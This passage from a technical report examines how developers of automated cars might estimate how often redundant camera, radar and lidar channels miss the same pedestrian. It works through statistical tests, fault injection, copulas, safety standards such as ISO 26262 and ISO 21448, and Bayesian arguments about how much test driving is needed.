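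A pass or fail result can mislead because the test statistic depends on sample size as well as correlation. The test can reject independence over a negligible correlation if the sample is large enough, or miss a correlation that would invalidate the multiplication argument if the sample is too small. An estimate of ρ with its margin of error is more useful. The threshold of 3.84 also relies on an approximation that needs an expected count of about five in every cell. For two channels that each miss one hazard in 1,000, meeting that condition takes about five million hazards.

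### Independent in fog and in clear air, but dependent overall

In an invented example, a tester records 11,000 encounters with pedestrians, 1,000 of them in fog. Each channel misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in fog.

| | Encounters | Channel A misses | Channel B misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
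| Fog | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| All | 11,000 | 300 | 300 | 8.2 | 41 |

Over all encounters, the two channels miss the same pedestrian five times as often as independence predicts. Channel B misses 14% of the pedestrians that channel A misses and 2.4% of the others, and the chi-squared statistic is 139. Fog causes all the dependence by making both channels worse at the same time, and within each kind of weather the channels miss the same pedestrian exactly as often as independence predicts.

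The developer can use the split to calculate the joint miss rate. If the car does not drive itself in fog, multiplying the clear-air probabilities gives a rate of one in 10,000. If it does, the developer can multiply the probabilities within each kind of weather and then average the results, weighted by how often each kind occurs.

Both calculations assume that the sensors' misses are independent within each kind of weather, but the clear-air row is poor evidence for that. It contains one joint miss, as independence predicts, but two or three would hardly have been surprising. If joint misses in clear air were twice as common as independence predicts, the tester would need about 100,000 clear-air encounters to have an 84% chance of noticing. Splitting the data further, for example by distance and lighting, leaves even fewer joint misses in each table.

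The choice of categories therefore matters. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that, on nuScenes, camera detection of pedestrians depended more on distance and apparent size, while lidar detection depended more on the pedestrian's speed and other attributes. Sorting encounters only by distance would capture much of what makes pedestrians hard for the camera to detect, but less of what makes them hard for the lidar. The most useful categories for joint failures are based on factors that affect both channels. Distance is one such factor, but sorting by distance alone did not remove the correlation in the data from Cao and colleagues.

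Sorting can also reveal dependence that the overall table hides. If one channel is weaker at night and the other by day, this difference lowers the overall correlation and can hide a positive correlation between their failures within each period.

Ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there, need a separate table. They can't be counted against a list of real objects, so the tester first has to decide what to count. One solution is to divide the road ahead into areas and record, for each moment, whether each channel reports something in an empty area. Berk and colleagues note that ghosts from two sensors must appear in about the same place to pass a vote, so a table that ignores position overcounts dangerous joint ghosts.

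### Estimating failures without reference truth

Labelling is expensive, and ordinary cars record far more driving than anyone could label. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) asked whether a tester could estimate sensor error rates just by comparing the sensors with one another. If so, manufacturers could collect the data from cars with human drivers and standard sensors.

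The method takes an area that several sensors cover and records, at each moment, which of them report an object there. Three sensors can produce eight patterns of reports. Whether an object was really there is a *latent variable*, which means that it affects the data but nobody observes it. If q is the probability that an object is present, then

P(pattern) = q × P(pattern | object) + (1 − q) × P(pattern | no object)

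If the sensors err independently, each conditional probability is the product of the sensors' separate probabilities of reporting or not reporting an object. Software finds the values of q, the miss probabilities and the ghost probabilities that best fit how often each pattern occurred. When two good sensors report an object and the third doesn't, the third has probably missed it, because two ghosts in the same place would be rarer. Over many moments, a sensor that often disagrees with the others gets a high estimated error rate.

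Three sensors provide just enough data to estimate the model's seven unknowns, which are q, three miss probabilities and three ghost probabilities. The frequencies of the eight patterns must add up to one, so only seven of them are independent. This leaves no data for estimating dependence. Five sensors provide 31 independent frequencies for 11 unknowns, so the model can include some dependence.

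Berk and colleagues showed on synthetic data that the method can recover both the sensors' reliabilities and the dependence between their errors if the tester assumes a suitable model of that dependence. They say the main challenge is checking this model without reference truth.

This check is impossible for one important kind of dependence. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 recorded moments, a pedestrian is ahead of the car in 2,000. In 100 of these, spray hides the pedestrian from all three sensors, and they give the same output as they would on an empty road. In the other 1,900, each sensor independently misses the pedestrian 10% of the time.

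| | True value | Estimate without reference truth |
|---|---|---|
| Moments with a pedestrian | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Misses by each sensor | 14.5% | 10% |
| Moments in which all three miss | about 102 | about 2 |

The sensors report exactly what they would if there were 1,900 pedestrians and no spray, so the model of independent errors fits perfectly. More data would not help, and neither would more sensors if the spray affected them too. Similarly, if all the sensors report a ghost just as they would a real object, the software counts it as real. The method can detect dependence when some sensors fail together and others still work, but it cannot detect a common cause that makes them all fail together.

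*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) tries to use only classifiers' answers to test whether their errors are independent. It suggests that larger disagreements with the independent model mean larger correlations, but leaves the exact relationship to future work. The spray example would pass any test that uses only the answers, because its reports fit the independent model exactly.

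Two studies have tried the Munich method on real data. In *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021) used an area that five sensors covered and checked the method's estimates against high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimates were of the same order of magnitude as the labelled values but did not match them exactly. That is encouraging for finding a bad sensor, but it is weak support for multiplying the sensors' miss probabilities together. If the method underestimated each of two miss probabilities by a factor of three, their product would be too low by a factor of nine.

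The second study, *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), used objects from a Waymo dataset. The researchers converted lists of objects into a yes-or-no record of whether each part of the surroundings was occupied. Some parameter settings gave estimates close to the true reliabilities, but the results were not robust to changes in the settings. This is a serious problem because the method is meant for testers without reference truth, who can't tell which settings to trust.

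*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows how to deal with this uncertainty openly. The study examined how often the display in a car with lane-keeping reports that the system can't see the lane markings well. It used 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 production car models, with no record of when the markings were actually hard to see. The researchers combined three signals: the display, the confidence of a separate camera system on the windscreen, and the driver's steering. Using a latent-variable model of a type first used to assess medical tests, they estimated that the display reported only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to see.

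The car's own camera and the added one may both perform poorly on the same stretch of road, and three signals are too few to measure how strongly their errors are correlated. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation three times, assuming an error correlation of a quarter, half and all of the maximum possible. The estimate of 47% became 42%, 39% and 45%. For Honda, the make with the best display, 79% fell to as little as 58%. Yang and colleagues conclude that shared errors would make the display look better than it is, so their main finding holds.

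The result still depends heavily on the added camera. The model's inferred truth closely followed that camera's confidence, which was low in 80% of the seconds the model classed as hard and in only 1% of the rest. If both cameras wrongly reported clear markings, only the driver's steering could reveal the error, and by the model's estimate the driver reacted strongly in only 29% of hard seconds.

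A small labelled sample would make these methods much safer. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest using a stronger network, or several, to label a large dataset approximately, then checking on a smaller hand-labelled part how well disagreements with those labels match real errors. The hand-labelled part has to include moments in which no sensor reported anything, because those moments contain the pedestrians that every sensor missed. Software can also use later parts of a recording to find earlier misses. A pedestrian whom every channel misses at 60 metres may be obvious at 20 metres, and the software can then work out where the person was a few seconds earlier. This finds hazards that the channels reported late, but not hazards that they never reported.

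### Provoking failures

Instead of waiting for failures, a tester can create the conditions that cause them. A weather chamber produces rain or fog of a chosen density, and a test track allows the same encounter to take place in dry and wet conditions. Such tests measure how often both channels fail in a given condition. The overall rate also depends on how common each condition is:

P(both fail) = sum over all conditions of P(condition) × P(both fail | condition)

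Berk and colleagues describe a method of this kind for lidar. The tester measures on a proving ground how detection depends on factors such as precipitation, temperature and light, then weights the results by how often those factors occur on real roads. This takes less testing than ordinary driving and is partly repeatable. However, the tester has to know the important factors beforehand and be able to measure them, and can account for their interactions only partly. This matters for joint failures because low sun on a wet road may be much worse for a camera than low sun or a wet road alone.

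Testers can also seek out hard conditions on public roads and reweight the results. In the invented fog table, one encounter in eleven took place in fog. If fog really accounts for only one in 100, the joint miss rate is

0.01 × 40/1,000 + 0.99 × 1/10,000 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

The unweighted table gives one joint miss in 268 encounters, which is far too pessimistic for ordinary driving. Ordinary driving would take about 82,000 encounters to produce the 41 joint misses that the test found in 11,000, so looking for fog reduced the number of encounters needed by a factor of more than seven.

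The reweighted figure is less certain than a figure based on 41 joint misses would normally be. After reweighting, the single joint miss in clear air counts as much as ten in fog and makes up a fifth of the total. The figure also depends on the weights. If fog accounted for two encounters in 100 instead of one, the joint miss rate would be 80% higher. Conditions that nobody thought to look for still have only a small chance of appearing, no larger than before and possibly smaller. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many proposals for reducing test driving and concluded that all had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace test driving.

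*Fault injection* is cheaper because it uses existing recordings. Software adds a simulated fault to the data, such as a cracked lens or missing laser points, and the tester compares the channel's output with and without it. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) released a toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* with 41 fault routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each routine has four severity levels and can affect bursts of consecutive frames. The toolkit labels every frame with the fault it contains.

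The toolkit covers hardware, environment, calibration and software faults, and also "synergistic" ones, in which two causes make each other worse. For example, a cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters the light. Many of these combinations affect a single sensor, so they are not joint failures of two channels. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier tools offered little coverage of compound faults. One exception, a test framework called FADE, injects camera and lidar faults that have the same environmental cause. The new toolkit's examples show what the damaged data look like, but users have to measure for themselves how often two channels fail on such data.

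Injected faults can't measure how often real faults coincide, because the tester decides when they occur. If software corrupts 5% of camera frames and 5% of lidar frames independently at random, both are corrupted in 0.25% of frames. If it corrupts the same frames for both, both are corrupted in 5%. The severities must also be consistent across sensors. Simulated fog that cuts the camera's range to 50 metres must weaken the lidar's echoes as much as real fog of that density would, and leave the radar almost unaffected. Results from a benchmark that corrupts each sensor separately can't be evidence of independence, because the test design already assumes it.

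Injection is good at revealing hidden connections between channels. A tester can corrupt only the camera data and compare the radar-and-lidar channel's output with its output on the original recording. If the channels are separate, that output should not change. On the research platform that Stelzer and colleagues built, this test would reveal a connection, because camera data help determine how much the fusion software relies on the range sensors. One changed output proves a connection, so the test doesn't depend on rare events, and a developer can repeat it with every software release.

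Werling and colleagues explain why this covers only part of the problem. Technical measures can often keep hardware and software faults in one component from affecting another, a property engineers call freedom from interference. But when sensors work as designed and still perform poorly, using different measuring principles can reduce the influence of common factors without eliminating it. For example, two channels could pass the injection test and both still miss a pedestrian in heavy snow.

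Full simulation could in principle cover weather, traffic and sensors together, and cover long distances at low cost. Berk and colleagues point out that developers would have to know in advance which effects matter and then show that the simulation reproduces them. Showing this is especially hard for shared failures, because a simulation may reproduce the camera's and the radar's individual miss rates correctly and still get their joint miss rate wrong. The developer would therefore have to validate the joint rate against real joint failures.

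### Extrapolating from smaller errors

Dangerous joint failures are rare, but smaller errors are common. For every pedestrian, a tester can record how much later each channel reported the person than an ideal sensor would have. Both channels are often slightly late, but very rarely so late that the car can't stop. Testers can extrapolate from the common delays to the rare ones using extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate floods worse than any on record.

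For two channels, the tester needs a model of each channel's delays and a model, called a *copula*, of how the two channels' delays occur together. The copula links the two distributions using only how extreme each value is for its own channel, for example whether it is among the worst 1%. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses a copula to link two distributions when estimating the risk from perception failures. *Modeling extremal dependence in multivariate and spatial problems* (2024), a guide to the statistics, explains that an estimate of the dependence between extreme values directly gives the probability that all the variables exceed high thresholds.

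Copulas that match on common errors can differ widely on rare ones. The next table compares two standard types, using values calculated from their formulas. The normal copula has a correlation of 0.5, and the Gumbel copula is set to match it on the worst one in 20 delays.

| The camera's delay is among its worst | Chance that the radar's is equally extreme, normal copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|
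| 1 in 20 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 21% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 21% |

If each sensor has a dangerous delay in one of every 100,000 encounters, the normal copula predicts a joint failure in one of every 10 million encounters and the Gumbel copula in one of every 480,000. A tester who recorded 5,000 encounters would have only 50 in the worst 1% of camera delays. The radar delay would also be in its worst 1% in about six of those 50 under the normal copula and eleven under the Gumbel copula, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

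As delays become more extreme, the last two columns approach a limit called the *tail dependence coefficient*. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) distinguishes this limit from the same probability at a finite threshold. The coefficient is zero for the normal copula and 0.21 for this Gumbel copula. For very rare failures, it plays the same role as the error correlation ρ, so choosing a normal copula means assuming that ρ shrinks towards zero as failures become rarer. Fitting the copula to all the data does not settle the choice because, as *A Family of Quantile Dependence Coefficients* (2024) notes, two variables can be weakly dependent in the middle of their range and strongly dependent at the extremes.

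Statisticians are developing more flexible methods. *A Geometric Framework for the Bayesian Estimation of Joint Environmental Extremes* (2026) uses samples of 5,000 simulated points to estimate joint event probabilities from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. The simulations use known copulas, so the researchers can compare their estimates with the true values, which a tester with real sensors wouldn't know.

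A more cautious approach is to calculate the result with several copulas. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) does this for cyberattacks and technical faults in automated vehicles, using normal, Gumbel and Frank copulas. For the two channels in the table, a developer who relied on the Gumbel result could claim that the second channel prevents about four in five of the first one's dangerous delays. This is a useful safety improvement, but it would reduce the test driving only about fivefold.

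Extrapolation also assumes that dangerous failures are extreme versions of common ones. This is plausible for spray, dirt and low sun, which delay detection a little when mild and a lot when severe. It is not plausible for a chain across a driveway that both networks have learned to treat as background. Neither channel reports the chain at all, and their delays in detecting pedestrians do not reveal the problem.

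## What can design analysis and safety standards establish?

Design analysis looks for causes of shared failures instead of counting the failures. For example, an engineer can see from a wiring diagram, without road testing, that one fuse feeds both the camera and the radar, so they can fail together. The car industry's standards require this analysis before a developer may take credit for redundancy. It is good at finding shared parts, but much less useful for estimating how often two working sensors will miss the same pedestrian.

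### Tracing what the channels share

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard on faults in electronics and software, requires a *dependent-failure analysis* wherever a safety argument relies on redundant parts. The analysis covers common-cause failures and cascading failures. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several parts fail. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015), which describes a tool used in aerospace, gives the example of debris from a burst engine. In a cascading failure, one part's failure makes another fail, as when a short circuit in the radar drains the camera's power supply. Independence requires freedom from interference, which rules out only cascading failures, and also requires that no common cause can make both parts fail.

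The engineers list everything the channels share, trace how each item could cause more than one channel to fail, add measures against such failures, and justify any remaining risk. The next table gives a brief example of this analysis for a camera channel and a radar-and-lidar channel.

| Shared item | How it could defeat both channels | Measure | What remains to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A short circuit stops every sensor | Two batteries with separate fuses | That a fault on one side can't drain the other |
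| Clock | Wrong time stamps shift every object | Two clocks that check each other | That the check notices small errors |
| Front of the car | Dirty spray covers all the sensors | Separate cleaning systems | That the car detects dirt early enough to slow down |
| Map and position | Both channels place a pedestrian outside the lane | A second position estimate from other data | How often both estimates are wrong |
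| Labels | Both networks learn to ignore the same object | Separate labelling teams and rules | Which objects both teams leave out |
| The scene | Snow hides a hazard from both channels | Different physics, and no automated driving in heavy snow | How often both still miss the same hazard |

Engineers can largely settle the first two rows by inspection and testing, for example by disconnecting one battery and checking that the other channel keeps working. The last row ends with a question about frequency, which they cannot answer from a diagram and could not answer precisely enough by test driving.

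The analysis also covers only the causes that somebody thought of. The xSAP tool treats all faults as independent except those its users have linked to a common cause. If they forget a common cause, the tool calculates a lower failure probability than it would with that cause included, and the result doesn't show the omission.

BMW's engineers use experiments to reduce this risk. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a team studies how four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle partly blocking the lane: how far the vehicle is offset, its angle, the automated car's speed, and rain. Changing one factor at a time, over 100 test runs, suggests that the angle doesn't matter, but testing all 16 combinations, over 96 runs, shows that it does. In the formula used to simulate the data, the angle has a large effect at high speed but none at low speed. The first experiment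 missed the effect because it varied the angle only at low speed.

Shared failures could easily go unnoticed in such combinations. Werling and colleagues also advise keeping a factor with only a weak effect in the analysis if it influences several redundant parts, because it might still raise the overall risk. One of their examples is stationary objects, which can be hard for both radar and lidar to distinguish from the background. Radar and lidar together form one of the two channels in the table, so that whole channel could miss a stopped car, leaving only the camera to detect it.

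### Why separate lists of causes are not enough

Engineers often record their analysis as a *fault tree*, which combines yes-or-no events using "and" and "or". If a collision requires both channels to miss an object, the tree joins the two misses with an "and", and engineers usually multiply their probabilities. Werling and colleagues find fault trees useful early in development, but say that they often can't describe a system's behaviour in enough detail and may handle common causes badly. They prefer a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. Each quantity has its own probability table or formula, which engineers can estimate from separate, smaller sets of data.

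*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) compares the two methods on a made-up perception system with two redundant sensors. One sensor has trouble with hidden and small objects, the other with dense traffic and distant objects. The two lists don't overlap, but dense traffic also hides objects, so the sensors' difficult conditions will tend to occur together.

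Suppose that 10% of pedestrians are partly hidden and 10% of encounters take place in dense traffic. One sensor has difficulty with partly hidden pedestrians and the other with dense traffic. Each misses one pedestrian in 20 in its difficult condition and one in 1,000 otherwise. If the two conditions occur independently, both sensors miss about 35 pedestrians per million. If half of the partly hidden pedestrians are in dense traffic, both miss about 131 per million, nearly four times as many. A fault tree with separate causes under each sensor would give the first figure. A Bayesian network would give the second, but only if the analyst had thought to link dense traffic with partly hidden pedestrians.

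Some dependencies also extend beyond the sensors. Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects obstacles and makes the road slippery, so late detection tends to coincide with long braking distances, which extra sensors would not shorten. Werling and colleagues warn that treating rain and road friction as independent could underestimate the risk.

### Splitting a requirement between two channels

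ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. A component normally inherits the highest grade among the requirements it serves. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the main exception, which is that a developer may split a requirement between two components and lower their grades if each can fulfil the requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. For example, a grade D requirement to brake for pedestrians could become two grade B requirements, one for each component.

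The two grade B channels must be independent. If they share a defect, they protect the pedestrian no better than one channel would, and the developer has only avoided the work that grade D requires.

The grades, though, mostly determine how carefully engineers must specify, build and check a channel. They don't limit how many pedestrians it may miss, and "sufficiently" doesn't refer to a correlation. A valid split therefore supports the claim that the channels were developed with enough care, but it doesn't justify multiplying their miss probabilities.

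ISO 26262 also tacitly assumes that a system can reach a safe state by switching itself off after a fault. But an automated car has to keep driving, at least until it can stop somewhere safe. If one channel has failed, the other must do this alone, and the car has no redundancy during that time.

### The beta-factor checklist

The general industrial standard IEC 61508 goes further and puts a number on common causes. Engineers choose the beta factor, the share of failures with a common cause, by answering a checklist. They score points if, for example, the channels' cables run separately, the sensors use different physical principles, different people designed the channels, and the equipment is protected from heat and dust. For sensors, the total translates into a beta factor as follows:

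| Score | Beta factor for sensors | Most that redundancy can reduce failures |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 1% | 100-fold |
| 70 to 120 | 2% | 50-fold |
| 45 to 70 | 5% | 20-fold |
| Below 45 | 10% | 10-fold |

Even the best score does not justify multiplying the two channels' hours between failures, as Mobileye does. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, the best score supports a figure of about one million hours between joint failures, not Weast's 100 million.

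For perception, even 1% to 10% may be too optimistic. The camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes and the networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested had much higher error correlations. They also failed far more often than a car's channels are allowed to, but the checklist doesn't show that the figure would fall to 1% with better detectors.

The checklist was made for equipment that breaks, such as an overheated circuit or a badly calibrated gauge, where an engineer can find the cause and guard against it. When a camera and a lidar both miss a pedestrian in fog, every part may be working as designed, and the common cause is outside the car. Most of the answers on the checklist would be the same in Phoenix as in a city with heavy snow, although the camera and lidar would fail together far more often in the snow.

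ISO 26262 calls for engineers to resolve every error they find, which Werling and colleagues consider its most important limitation for automated driving. If a car is required to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate the person to within one metre, intensive testing will always turn up some cases in which a current system fails, and there may be no defect to repair. Engineers can make such failures rarer, but they then need a limit on how often the failures may occur. Werling and colleagues mention the beta-factor model as one way to represent dependence between failures when calculating their rate, and point out that rare failures provide little data for estimating the model's parameters.

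### What ISO 21448 accepts

ISO 21448 is a better fit because it covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. One of its annexes discusses redundancy as a way to reduce testing. As Betschinske and colleagues describe it, a developer may derive a separate test target for each channel if each can perform the function alone, the function is safe as long as at least one channel works correctly, and the channels share no failure modes. If they share failure modes, the developer has to include the dependence in the statistical model.

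The standard thus allows Mobileye's reasoning in principle, but the developer must establish the main assumption behind it. More broadly, Werling and colleagues complain that ISO 21448 is vague about how to divide the risk limit for a whole vehicle into limits for its components, an approach it suggests for cars that drive without supervision.

Under the "either" rule, the second condition holds for misses but not for ghosts, so a developer who uses this rule can reduce testing only for misses.

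Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, rated ten ways of reducing test driving on four criteria, though they stress that the ratings are subjective. Redundancy did well on two criteria because its effect can be calculated and the method has no major missing steps. It got a middling rating for threats to validity, which come mainly from overlooked dependence, and a bad one for the knowledge it requires. The tester should have a full model of the system's internals, including the software and its interfaces, because a simplified model might leave out a connection between channels. A carmaker that buys its camera system from one supplier and its radar from another may find a full model hard to obtain.

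They also point out that confidence in the whole system can be difficult to work out from separate tests of its channels. A simple rule, which ISO 21448 uses for a related calculation, is to add the doubts about each channel. If each channel passes its test at 97.5% confidence, both results hold together with at least 95% confidence. By the zero-failure rule, each test then takes 3.7 times the mean distance between failures instead of 3.0. This extra testing is small compared with the work of showing independence.

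Their rating for missing steps therefore seems generous. The formulas are ready to use, but they require a value for the dependence between the channels, and for rare failures no method can measure that dependence with much less driving than testing the whole car would take.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that in most cases redundancy can reduce testing only for subfunctions. For a complex function such as automatic emergency braking, they consider a fully independent second channel "neither economically feasible nor desirable". Mobileye's aim is more ambitious, since each of its channels is supposed to detect everything the car must react to. BMW's separate channels, which check only whether an object is too close, are more like the subfunctions Betschinske and colleagues describe.

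### Newer standards and the UN regulation

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the two older car standards to machine learning and concentrates more on data and development tools. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that somebody has already converted the vehicle's risk limit into an error rate for each AI component. It can help a developer show that a camera network meets its error rate, but the right rate depends on how often the other channels fail at the same time, which has to be established first. The American standard UL 4600 is organised around a safety case for the whole vehicle. It sets no pass-or-fail limit for safety, so it can't provide a limit on dependence between channels either.

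Regulators have also chosen the safety case. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026, and that they take effect in January 2027. The regulations are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries in two different vehicle agreements.

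Unlike older vehicle regulations, the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring of the cars in service, according to Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group. This explanation, given in March, appears in session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Manufacturers must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the global text, *ADS* (2026).

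A manufacturer that relies on redundant channels will therefore presumably have to defend their independence in its safety case, and the authority will have to judge that defence. This allows the manufacturer to present figures and be open about its doubts, but two authorities could also reach different verdicts on the same car. A guidance document is supposed to prevent this by explaining the requirements and the evidence for them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that it is still a draft, with more restructuring expected before a meeting in September 2026. The regulations themselves will also change, and the drafting group has to deliver its final proposals for amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

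### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Multiplying two probabilities is justified in one design even though nobody has shown that its channels fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed the argument from a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two systems there can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It had to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor must shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably hope that its design has no faults.

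Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that its design contains some fault that could ever make it fail. If B is perfect, the system can't fail, whatever A does. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A fails. The system therefore fails only if A fails *and* B is imperfect:

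P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because p_B is the probability that B contains a fault. Whether it does was settled when engineers built it and does not depend on the demand. If A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, but that does not make B more likely to contain a fault. With two ordinary channels, a hard demand makes both more likely to fail, so multiplying their failure probabilities underestimates the chance that they fail together.

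With p_A at one in 1,000 and p_B at one in 100, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby then add a term, C, for problems that would defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, following the limit that British nuclear assessors apply to claims about common causes. The total is then one failure in 50,000 demands. Better channels hardly improve on this because C remains. If both probabilities were one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000.

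BMW's example of a partly blocked lane allowed one failure in two million encounters. C alone would be 20 times that rate. Littlewood and Rushby think that one in ten million could be plausible for common causes alone, but that they need the larger figure to cover other links between the assessor's doubts. For instance, if A fails in testing, an assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, which would also cast doubt on B. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have faults but almost never fails. Their version still allows doubts about the two channels to be linked.

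The bound is also an average over two possibilities. With p_B at one in 100, there is a 99% chance that B always works and a 1% chance that it may give no protection when A fails. These possibilities don't balance out across a fleet, because every car has the same design and would share any fault in B.

### Could a perception channel be perfect?

A channel that recognises objects can't meet this standard. Perfection means never failing, however long the channel operates, and Littlewood and Rushby write that a single failure in the final testing destroys the claim. Fränzle and Hein, in *Safer Than Perception*, note that in poor visibility, detection rates often drop below two thirds and classification accuracy can easily fall below 90%. At those rates, a tester would find a miss on the first day. Fränzle and Hein expect the error rates of any perception system with learned components to remain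 orders of magnitude above what society will accept.

A much simpler channel could ignore what objects are and brake whenever enough laser pulses return from the car's path. Engineers could perhaps prove that the software follows this rule, but the claim of perfection has to cover the design of the whole channel, including its sensor. Even with that proof, a dark coat could return too few pulses to trigger braking, or fog could absorb them. Littlewood and Rushby give a cautionary example from aviation. Airbus uses diverse flight-control software, but the software that filtered spikes out of sensor data had no diverse backup. In 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth in Australia because the filtering method was poor.

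The simple channel would also brake for fog and spray. A needless shutdown at a nuclear power station mostly costs money, but needless hard braking on a motorway can kill the driver behind. The channel would therefore have to almost never miss an obstacle or detect one that isn't there.

Other parts of the car could qualify, such as BMW's voter, which only counts braking requests, or a monitor that checks whether the planned path keeps the distances required by RSS. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) proposes a supervisor of this general kind, which takes over from the main driving channel when certain safety conditions no longer hold. Two of its design principles, avoiding common-cause failures between the channels and keeping their designs coherent, may conflict. If the supervisor receives the main channel's list of objects, it can catch a planning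 error but cannot detect a pedestrian missing from the list. If it uses its own sensors instead, it becomes another imperfect perception channel.

A perfect monitor is also useless if the rest of the system ignores it. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate device could have triggered a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Uber delayed emergency braking for a similar reason in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

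Fränzle and Hein suggest making the driving decision less sensitive to perception errors. For example, a car may have to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It needs to detect only some part of the obstacle to decide that it has to pass, and mistaking a bin for a tyre does no harm. But before deciding that passing is safe, it must not miss any approaching car or motorcycle, so a single error can be fatal. Their method rewrites such conditions into ones that are equivalent in the real world but tolerate more errors. This could make a car safer than the error rate of its perception would suggest. How much safer depends on whether errors within one scene occur together, so independence matters even within a single channel.

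### How far can design evidence shorten the drive?

ISO 21448 allows developers to reduce test driving by using expert knowledge of similar systems. In Bayesian statistics, such knowledge is expressed as a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test. Betschinske and colleagues found no generally accepted method for turning expert knowledge into a prior. Until there is one, they recommend treating all failure rates as equally plausible, which requires the same driving distance as the zero-failure rule.

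In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the design evidence can support, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Strigini, Zhao and other researchers in Littlewood's group have applied it to road testing.

Suppose the car must have no more than p joint failures an hour. From the design analysis, the assessor believes with probability θ that the true rate is at most a tenth of p, and states nothing else. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly p/10 with probability θ, and otherwise only just above p. A poor car is then as hard as possible to distinguish from a good one. After n hours without a joint failure, the probability that the car meets its target is

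θe^(−np/10) / (θe^(−np/10) + (1 − θ)e^(−np))

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the amount of driving required. The last column is based on an assumed target of one joint failure per 100 million hours and an assumed speed of 30 miles per hour.

| Belief before driving (θ) | Driving without a joint failure, as a multiple of 1/p | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 17 billion |
| 50% | 3.3 | 9.8 billion |
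| 80% | 1.7 | 5.2 billion |
| 90% | 0.83 | 2.5 billion |
| 94% | 0.21 | 640 million |

To reach 95% confidence, an assessor who starts at 50% needs slightly more driving than the nine billion miles required by the zero-failure rule. One who starts at 90% needs less than a third of that, but this is still about nine times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. Even an assessor who starts at 94% needs more than twice Waymo's total. The design analysis therefore has to provide almost all of the confidence, and any feasible amount of driving is unlikely to reveal that an assessor's initial confidence was too high.
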